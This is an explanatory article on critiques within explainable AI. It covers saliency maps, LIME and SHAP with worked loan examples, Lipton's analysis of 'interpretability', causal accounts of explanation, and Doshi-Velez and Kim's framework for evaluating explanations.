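# The self-critique of explainable AI: definitions, rigor and post-hoc explanation

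## What did explainable AI offer, and how did its tools work?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces the field back to at least the early 1990s. It grew fast in the 2010s, as hospitals and courts adopted models that nobody could follow, and researchers produced general-purpose tools that were supposed to explain any model. From 2016 on, researchers within the field criticized both these tools and the vocabulary around them.

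Most of the argument concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. The model receives each case as a set of features, which are measured properties such as an applicant's income, a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. It usually outputs a score or probability for each class.

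Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Size alone can make a function too complicated. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, put ResNet, a common image classifier, at about 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every one of those numbers and still not understand how it works. A secret commercial formula, however, might fit on one page, and publishing it would solve the problem.

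### The pneumonia model

The standard case for wanting to see inside a model comes from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project of the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

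The comparison also included a set of rules that people could read, one of which predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule when deciding whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatics the care that produced their good outcomes.

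The project team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received prompt care and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression for use on real patients, even though it was less accurate. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it.

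In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up one curve for each of 46 features and one grid for each of ten pairs of features. The asthma effect turned up again, but this time an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care.

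Their 2015 model is interpretable because its designers restricted its form so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. With post-hoc explanation, a separate method explains a black box's output after training and leaves the model unchanged. Lipton (2016) associates interpretable models with the question of how a model works, and post-hoc explanations with the question of what else it can tell us. The same paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no settled meaning. Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions, but the approach is attractive because developers could keep their most accurate model and add the explanation later. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) depicted accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off in its call for proposals for a program named Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

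### Saliency maps

Many post-hoc tools produce a feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to one output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one output to divide among them, so there are infinitely many ways to divide it. Every method therefore has to add its own assumptions.

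For images the scores make a picture, the saliency map, which shows which pixels mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the basic recipe. They start from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight settles its importance, because a large weight means that a small change in the pixel moves the score a lot. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a straight-line approximation will do, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

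$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here *x* is the image, *S* is the network's score for one class, and *E(x)* is the explanation, with one number for every input value. The computation takes a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same kind of pass to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the sign and, for a colour picture, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They also used the maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. Their network had been trained only on class labels, not on object locations.

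A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. Once the score has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for a feature that produced the whole score. This problem, called gradient saturation, prompted several variants, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes and tests. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline image, often a blank one, to the real image. Other variants aim at cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps a rough layout of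 the picture, so it marks regions rather than single pixels.

### LIME, SHAP and a refused loan

Gradients require access to the network's insides. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only permission to feed inputs in and read outputs off. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the black box, in the neighbourhood of one input. They first describe the input in pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. They switch off random subsets of the pieces, run the black box on each altered version and record the output. Each altered version gets a weight according to how closely it resembles the original. Finally they fit a linear model to the weighted records, with a cap on how many pieces may count, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation.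 In symbols, LIME picks the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the black box, *g* is a candidate from the class *G* of simple models, *z* is an altered version of the input *x* and *z′* is its on-or-off description. The weight π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) shrinks as *z* moves away from *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty on complicated surrogates. With 5,000 altered versions, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

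Ribeiro and colleagues gave a good example of how this could help. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would have had reason to trust a classifier that was bound to fail on posts from anywhere else.

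SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also scores each feature by comparing outputs with and without it. It bases the scores on Shapley values from game theory, which divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players according to what each adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction as the proceeds.

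Credit is a natural place to try both. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) point out in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* that an applicant whom an algorithm turns down will want to know why, either to do better next time or to challenge the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's black box estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and that its average output over all applicants is 0.70. For one applicant with a low income and several missed payments it gives 0.20, and the lender refuses the loan. The explainer can hide either fact from the model by filling in typical values.

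| Facts the model receives | Output | Weight in the LIME fit |
|---|---|---|
| Income and missed payments | 0.20 | 1 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments only | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.2 |

The best weighted linear fit to these four rows starts at 0.80, then subtracts 0.24 for the income and 0.34 for the missed payments. Those two coefficients are LIME's explanation. The fit gives the applicant 0.22, close to the black box's 0.20.

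Shapley values come from revealing the facts one at a time. If the income comes first, the output drops from 0.70 to 0.60, a change of −0.10, and the missed payments then take it down to 0.20, a change of −0.40. In the other order the missed payments account for −0.20 and the income for −0.30. The orders disagree because the two facts do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. SHAP averages over the orders, which gives −0.20 for income and −0.30 for missed payments, and 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.30 is exactly 0.20. For any number of features the formula is

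$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset without feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the output to expect when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a uniqueness proof. They require that the scores and the average output add up to the actual output, that an absent feature score zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. In the loan example, LIME's fit broke the first condition, giving 0.22 instead of 0.20. If the weights on the first and last rows go to infinity, as Lundberg and Lee's theorem prescribes,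 the same linear fit returns scores of −0.20 and −0.30.

The proof leaves some practical choices open. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. It also has to fill in the hidden features, and the usual shortcut treats features as independent, which can produce combinations that no real applicant has. A Shapley value also doesn't show how much the score would change if the feature changed. Our applicant might take −0.30 to mean that her missed payments lowered her score by 0.30, but with a typical payment record the model would have given her 0.60, which is 0.40 higher.

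### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Critics of explainable AI often use three terms for the quality of an explanation, which authors have often confused. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process language, did most to separate them. Fidelity is the rate at which an explanation that is itself a model gives the same output as the black box. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A surrogate that refuses the same loans as the black box, but uses postcode where the black box uses income, has high fidelity and no faithfulness. A fluent paragraph about prudent lending may be plausible but have neither fidelity nor faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues call a good LIME fit "locally faithful",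 but their loss *L* compares only outputs and so measures fidelity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of faithfulness and plausibility.

### The COMPAS data and the critical papers

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, derives the score from 137 questions using an undisclosed calculation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the predictions for more than 10,000 of them with what happened over the next two years. Critics dispute ProPublica's conclusions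 about race, but researchers have continued to use the data as a test bed. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), for example, used data on 6,172 defendants.

The main critical papers, by year of first appearance:

- 2016: Lipton, on the many meanings of "interpretability".
- 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim, on how to test explanations; Miller, on what the social sciences know about how people explain things.
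- 2018: Adebayo and colleagues, on whether saliency maps depend on what the network learned; Rudin, against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.
- 2019: Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, on whether attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word of the input counts inside a language model) explain its answers; Wiegreffe and Pinter, in reply to Jain and Wallace; Kaur and colleagues, on experts who trust explanations too readily; Slack and colleagues, on biased models that LIME and SHAP fail to expose (a preprint, with the conference version following in 2020).
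- 2020: Jacovi and Goldberg, on faithfulness.

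## Does "interpretability" have a definite meaning?

By 2016 many papers called their models interpretable, but few defined the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, considered two possible reasons. Either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it might have what he called a "quasi-scientific character". The literature suggested to him that the term was ill-defined, because authors wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons and disagreed about which properties made a model interpretable.

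### What people want from an interpretable model

Researchers usually grade a classifier by comparing its outputs with the known answers. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something this comparison leaves out. A hiring algorithm, for example, should pick productive people lawfully and ethically, but developers struggle to write law and ethics into the quantity that training minimises. Lipton found five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

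Trust by itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model will be right, testing the model's accuracy is enough, and interpretability adds nothing. It can also mean feeling at ease, and some people feel more at ease with a model they understand, whether or not the understanding is useful. A third meaning is willingness to hand over control, and here it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If its mistakes fall on cases that people also get wrong, nothing is lost by handing over control, but a model with the same error rate that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor.

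Lipton uses "causality" for the hope that a model's associations will suggest causes for scientists to test. Training doesn't guarantee this, since an unmeasured factor may cause both of the associated variables. Transferability is a model's ability to keep working in conditions that differ from its training data. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would have failed in new conditions, and credit scores have a similar weakness. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, without becoming more able to repay. The American scoring company FICO acknowledges that people can manipulate their scores, and it chose logistic regression partly for its interpretability.

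The aim of informativeness is to help a person decide. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases may do that without revealing anything about its workings. Fair and ethical decisions require more. Lipton argues that for people to contest a decision, the explanation must make claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision when they are. He found little published work on this. The aims can also conflict, because a lender that publishes its formula so that applicants can contest a refusal also makes the formula easier to game.

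### Three senses of transparency

Lipton calls a model transparent when people understand how it works, and he distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A large model may still take few steps to run. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may contain 1,023 questions but need only ten of them for any one patient.

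*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. People often consider linear models decomposable, because each weight seems to give the strength of the link between one feature and the outcome. Lipton warns that these weights are fragile, using flu vaccination as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 frail people have had the vaccine, and 200 of 1,000 healthy people. Among the frail, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the healthy, the figures are 2% and 4%. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, yet over all 2,000 people, 8.4% of the vaccinated catch flu and only 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. Adding frailty as a feature changes the weight on vaccination to −6 points.

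*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single best solution (as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others), but there is no such guarantee for a deep network. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### A linear model against a small network

Lipton wrote the paper partly to question the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. An invented example shows how much the truth of this claim depends on what "interpretable" means. Suppose a hospital takes ten measurements from each patient, and a weighted sum of the ten predicts badly. The developers therefore give the linear model every product of up to four measurements, such as age squared or age times blood pressure, for a total of 1,000 features. They could instead use a small network on the ten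 raw measurements. Each of its three hidden units computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, and the network then combines the three results.

| Sense | Linear model with 1,000 features | Network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 2,000 multiplications and additions, or five and a half hours at ten seconds each | 69 operations, or under twelve minutes |
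| Decomposability | Age occurs in 286 features, so no single weight gives its effect | The inputs are ordinary measurements, but the hidden units have no obvious meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency | Training has one provable best solution | No guarantee |

The network is far easier to work through by hand, the linear model is easier to train predictably, and neither does well on decomposability. The example favours the network, since a linear model on the ten raw measurements would have only eleven parameters, and networks that classify images have millions. But Lipton claimed only that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable, and one such case is enough to show that. He also gives a reason to expect such cases in practice: a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a network that works on raw data.

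He extends the point to rule lists and decision trees, which can also grow until nobody can follow them. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, take up this argument and conclude that designers have to work for interpretability whatever type of model they choose. They point out that researchers in fuzzy logic, an older branch of AI that builds systems from rules with degrees of truth, had been studying the problem for years.

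### Explanations after the fact

Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations into four kinds. Text explanations put reasons into words, sometimes using a second model trained on human explanations. Visualisations try to show what a network has learned. When researchers altered pictures to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the network had trained on so many animals. Local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME, describe the model's behaviour around one input, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. Explanations by example list the cases that the network represents as most similar to the input, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment.

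If people are interpretable at all, he writes, it is in this post-hoc sense. We can't inspect how a colleague reached a decision, and that process may differ from the one by which she explains it. So anyone who calls people interpretable because they can give reasons, and networks uninterpretable because nobody can follow their workings, is using the word in two senses.

Lipton worries that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares this to college admissions, where officers have attributed decisions to virtues like "leadership" or "originality" and so disguised racial or gender discrimination. He made this argument in 2016 by analogy, without an experiment on a machine-learning model. He was blunter in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection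 of researchers' opinions, where he said that the economic role of an interpretability method is often "to placate a consumer".

He was just as wary of giving up predictive power for transparency. A transparent model may help win doctors' trust now, but if it predicts worse, it may work against the longer-term goal of better health care. Lipton wants developers to check that they need transparency and aren't just giving in to an institution's prejudice against new methods. The pneumonia team of the 1990s would probably pass this check, because they gave up accuracy to avoid a danger they could name.

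Lipton (2017) named *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* after a stock argument for interpretable models, and complained that few of the people who use it have asked doctors what they would accept. He again distinguished several senses of "interpretable". A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, and may be in the sense of giving verbal reasons if someone adds a post-hoc method, but it "decidedly" isn't in the sense of explaining what it depends on in the world. The answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. He advised dropping the general word, choosing among the specific definitions and arguing about which ones matter.

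### Attempts at a shared definition

Gilpin and colleagues tried to give the word a clearer meaning by judging explanations on two scales. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals in a way people can understand, and complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network is perfectly complete but impossible to understand. Because the two qualities conflict, they want researchers to test a method at several levels of detail. They also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description if users can't understand its limitations, which is close to Lipton's worry about placating people.

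Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, start from the knowledge that a person gets out. For them interpretable machine learning means using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. They set three requirements:

- *Predictive accuracy*: the model fits the data well.
- *Descriptive accuracy*: the interpretation correctly reports what the model has learned.
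- *Relevancy*: the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem it has chosen.

These requirements distinguish an accurate interpretation of a bad model from an inaccurate interpretation of a good one. The asthma rule did well on all three, since it came from a real pattern, people could read it directly, and it alerted the doctors to a danger. But the framework doesn't define "insight", which was the source of most of Lipton's difficulty. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a medical-statistics paper that adopts the framework, also shifts the meaning of relevancy, using it to mean that the audience can reasonably understand the result rather than learn something useful from it.

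The two proposals don't define the same thing either. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that understanding how a system operates is, at least on the face of it, different from using it to extract knowledge.

The related word "explainability" adds to the confusion. Gilpin and colleagues treat explainability as the stronger requirement, so that every explainable model is interpretable but not vice versa. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus and colleagues reverse the order. They hold that deep networks already have explanations, such as chains of causes, and that interpretation is a further step that turns an explanation into one people understand better. Beisbart and Räz reply that researchers who try to make a network interpretable don't start with an explanation that they want to clarify. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation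 Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and found no agreed meaning.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Describing a system's internals so that people understand them | The same, plus enough completeness to defend and audit the system |
| *What is Interpretability?* | Making an existing explanation easier to understand | Having an explanation, which networks already do |
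| Löfström and colleagues | A passive property of the model | Something a method actively does for a user |
| Rudin | Restricting the model's form | Building a separate account of a black box |

Rudin and her co-authors complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for them.

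### A definition for each domain, or none at all

Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain, and she doesn't look for a general definition. In her view, an interpretable model usually obeys a restriction on its form that is useful to someone or reflects knowledge of the subject. For example, a lender might require that the estimated risk never fall when missed payments rise. For tables of meaningful features, she often favours sparse models, which use few features, because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. Sparsity may not be useful in other domains.

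This approach fits Lipton's demand that anyone who claims interpretability should define it first. Anyone can count a model's features or check whether a risk score rises with missed payments. But the criterion "useful to someone" would admit almost any model, so the approach is only as good as the restriction the developers write down.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argues that terms like "interpretability" are neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into technical practice, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. She concludes that developers should pursue those goals directly, by whatever methods work. If the worry is discrimination, for example, they can measure how the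 model treats different groups without first defining interpretability.

Beisbart and Räz think this is too quick, because understanding may be valuable in itself, and interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money, which people can want before they know what they will spend it on. The comparison with money is limited, since interpretability has no agreed unit. The pneumonia model makes a better case against Krishnan. A direct test needs a target specified in advance, so the 1990s team could have tested for the asthma effect, but not for the further patterns that came to light only when Caruana and colleagues read their model's curves. Still, decomposability, one of Lipton's specific senses of interpretability, is what helped there, and his advice to say which sense is meant would have served as well as the general word.

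### Is explainable AI really about causes?

In March 2026 Amir-Hossein Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, proposed a foundation for the whole field. He agrees that researchers share no definition and no method, but denies that this is because no correct explanation exists to measure against. The correct explanation, he argues, is the one given by the true causal model of the system. The formal tool is a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its causes, along with a probability distribution for outside influences. For the pneumonia patients, a simple one might be

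$$C=f_C(A,U_C),\qquad D=f_D(A,C,U_D)$$

where *A* is whether the patient has asthma, *C* is whether she gets intensive care, *D* is whether she dies, and the *U* terms stand for everything else. Such a model answers three kinds of question. An observational question asks how often asthmatics die in the data, and the answer is rarely. An interventional question asks how often they would die if the hospital sent them home. To answer it, one deletes the equation for *C*, sets *C* to "no" and recomputes *D*. A counterfactual question concerns one patient who survived in intensive care and asks whether she would have survived at home. One first infers her *U* values from what happened, then changes *C* and recomputes. The 1990s models could answer only the observational question, and the hospital needed the interventional one.

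Karimi maps existing methods onto six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a given decision, and why the decision would differ for another input. He then offers two theorems. Under standard assumptions, such as no unmeasured common causes, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. It is also necessary, because any model with a different equation or a different distribution of outside influences will get at least one answer wrong.

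The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so sufficiency follows almost at once. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models differ on at least one of the six questions, which, given that definition, is already the theorem. He replies that he is setting up an ideal that nobody has but everyone can try to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics. He also admits that the true model is rarely available, that the number of cases needed to learn it may grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that several causal models often fit the same observations.

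The ideal is useful for some purposes. Suppose a post-hoc method tells a refused loan applicant that she would have been approved with a higher level of education. Karimi points out that getting a degree would also make her older and probably change her salary, so the advice may fail. Causal reasoning reveals this problem and is directly relevant to two of Lipton's aims, causality and transferability. Murdoch and colleagues had kept causal inference separate from interpretable machine learning, arguing that most interpretations describe non-causal relationships.

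Karimi's definition doesn't answer Lipton, however. A neural network's causal model is already known, because its layers are the equations. By this definition, a full list of ResNet's 50 million parameters and operations would be an accurate and complete explanation of how it turns pictures into labels. Gilpin and colleagues had already used such a list as their example of an explanation that is complete but useless to people. Karimi acknowledges the problem, saying that someone must translate the low-level equations into concepts that suit the audience, and that no single set of concepts is correct. That leaves open how simple the translation must be and for whom, which is the question Lipton found nobody had settled. Karimi also allows that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases, so the user's purpose still decides what counts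 as an explanation.

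## How should an explanation be tested?

If what counts as an explanation depends on the user's purpose, researchers can test an explanation by giving it to users and measuring whether it serves that purpose. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a way to organise such tests. They found two common habits in the literature. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as rule lists, was interpretable, and then presented an algorithm to search for the best model in the class.

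Both habits, they wrote, rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't dismiss this, because explanations are meant for people and people had found these ones reasonable. But intuition can't settle harder comparisons, such as whether a model that uses three features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with three typical past cases, or whether a doctor at a bedside needs the same kind of explanation as a scientist with a week to spare. Their own definition of interpretability, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", doesn't answer such questions either, and they wanted experiments to answer them.

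### Incomplete problems and uncertain ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when a problem's formal statement is incomplete, meaning that it leaves something out and the resulting error can't be quantified. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers who combine several sensor readings to locate a missile are uncertain about its position, but they can calculate the margin of error.

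In the pneumonia project, records of a million more patients would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed the asthma pattern, because the formal task did not account for the care that patients received.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind:

- *Scientific understanding*: a researcher wants knowledge, and nobody can write down completely what knowledge is.
- *Safety*: developers of a complex system can't list every situation in which it might fail.
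- *Ethics*: a notion of fairness may be too abstract to put into code, or a bias may be one that nobody thought of in advance.
- *Mismatched objectives*: the model optimises a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- *Trade-offs between objectives*: privacy and accuracy may both have exact definitions, but people may still have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

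An explanation is one way to make such gaps visible. Some systems don't need one, either because their mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems as examples.

The statistician Roger Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, doubted that this division would last. He agreed that he only cares whether he likes the films Netflix recommends, whereas a study of air pollution and lung cancer may need a more interpretable model. But he argued that lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not", because when a system goes wrong, its owners need to know which part to change. He expected interpretability to follow the path of reproducibility in science, which researchers once demanded only of some kinds of study and now increasingly expect of all. Peng's argument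 concerns repair after a failure, while Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether users need an explanation for each output. The owners of a postcode sorter could need to know how to repair it even if its users don't need each output explained.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by how close they come to real use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. If an explainer is for doctors who diagnose a disease, the test is whether doctors diagnose better with it. The researchers should also compare the explainer's output with explanations that human experts write for one another.

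*Human-grounded evaluation* uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. It costs less and makes it easier to recruit many participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three laboratory tasks:

- *Forced choice*: participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- *Forward simulation*: participants see an input and an explanation and work out what the model's output was.
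- *Counterfactual simulation*: participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of rules in a list, instead of experiments on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the type of model or the proxy. They also accept it for methods too new for user studies, and where experiments on people would be unethical.

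The levels can give conflicting results. Suppose a hospital's black-box model estimates the risk of death from pneumonia and has learned to rate asthmatics as low-risk. Explainer A lists the three features with the highest scores for each patient, and explainer B lists eight. For most asthmatics, asthma ranks fifth, so only B shows it.

At the functional level, a developer counts the features and prefers A. At the human-grounded level, volunteers read cards that describe patients. In the forward task, they say whether the black box rated each patient high-risk or low-risk, and they do better with A because a list of three features is quicker to use. In the counterfactual task, they might read about an asthmatic with a low risk score and have to say what would make the score high. The correct answer is to remove the asthma. This makes no medical sense, but volunteers are scored on whether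 their answers match what the model does.

At the application level, doctors read past records and decide which patients to send home. The records include 40 asthmatics whom the black box wrongly rates as safe. Without any explanation, the doctors send 20 of them home, and with notes from an experienced colleague, they send five home.

| Level | Measure | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
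| Functionally-grounded | Features to read per patient | 3 | 8 |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers' correct guesses of the model's output | 85% | 75% |
| Application-grounded | Asthmatics wrongly sent home, out of 40 | 18 | 8 |

Only the test with doctors shows that B is the better tool for this hospital. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want the levels to inform one another. Here, researchers would learn from the doctors' results that brevity is a poor proxy for this task and that the volunteers' cards should include more patients the black box gets wrong.

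Real proxies have failed in similar ways. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which focusing on high fidelity was misleading. As the number of features grew, explainers that produce rules failed to recover all the features in the true rules.

### Objections to testing on people

Tests on people have drawbacks too, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects the main complaints. Researchers often recruit participants through online platforms that pay badly and are lightly regulated, and other teams can rarely replicate the results. People also favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that correctly reports a model's odd behaviour may score poorly in a user study.

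Stefanowski describes a survey that Zofia Frąckowiak ran for a master's thesis. For each photograph of an animal, 148 respondents saw up to six highlighted versions from three explanation methods and picked at most two. The methods scored 1,045, 763 and 643 points. Respondents had also said which parts of each animal they considered important, and some of their choices correlated strongly with those answers. One method's score, for example, rose with the expectation of seeing an elephant's trunk. The survey therefore measured plausibility, at least in part. If a network recognised elephants by the grass behind them, an accurate map would highlight the grass, and few respondents would pick that map.

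This objection applies most strongly to forced choice. In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the model did, so an explanation that merely sounds right will mislead participants when the model behaves strangely, if the test includes such cases.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a way to learn which explanations suit which tasks. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. In their example, one cell would record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

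Researchers could then factorise the matrix, which means approximating it with a few numbers for each row and each column:

$$M_{tm}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_{tk}\,v_{mk}$$

Here *M<sub>tm</sub>* is performance on task *t* with method *m*, the *u* values describe the task, the *v* values describe the method, and *K* is a small number of hidden factors. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how a viewer will rate a film from other viewers' ratings. The following invented matrix includes one combination that nobody has tried.

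| Task | Short rule list | Additive curves | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors at the bedside | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spotting abusive posts | 0.7 | ? | 0.6 |
| Exploring a large biological dataset | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

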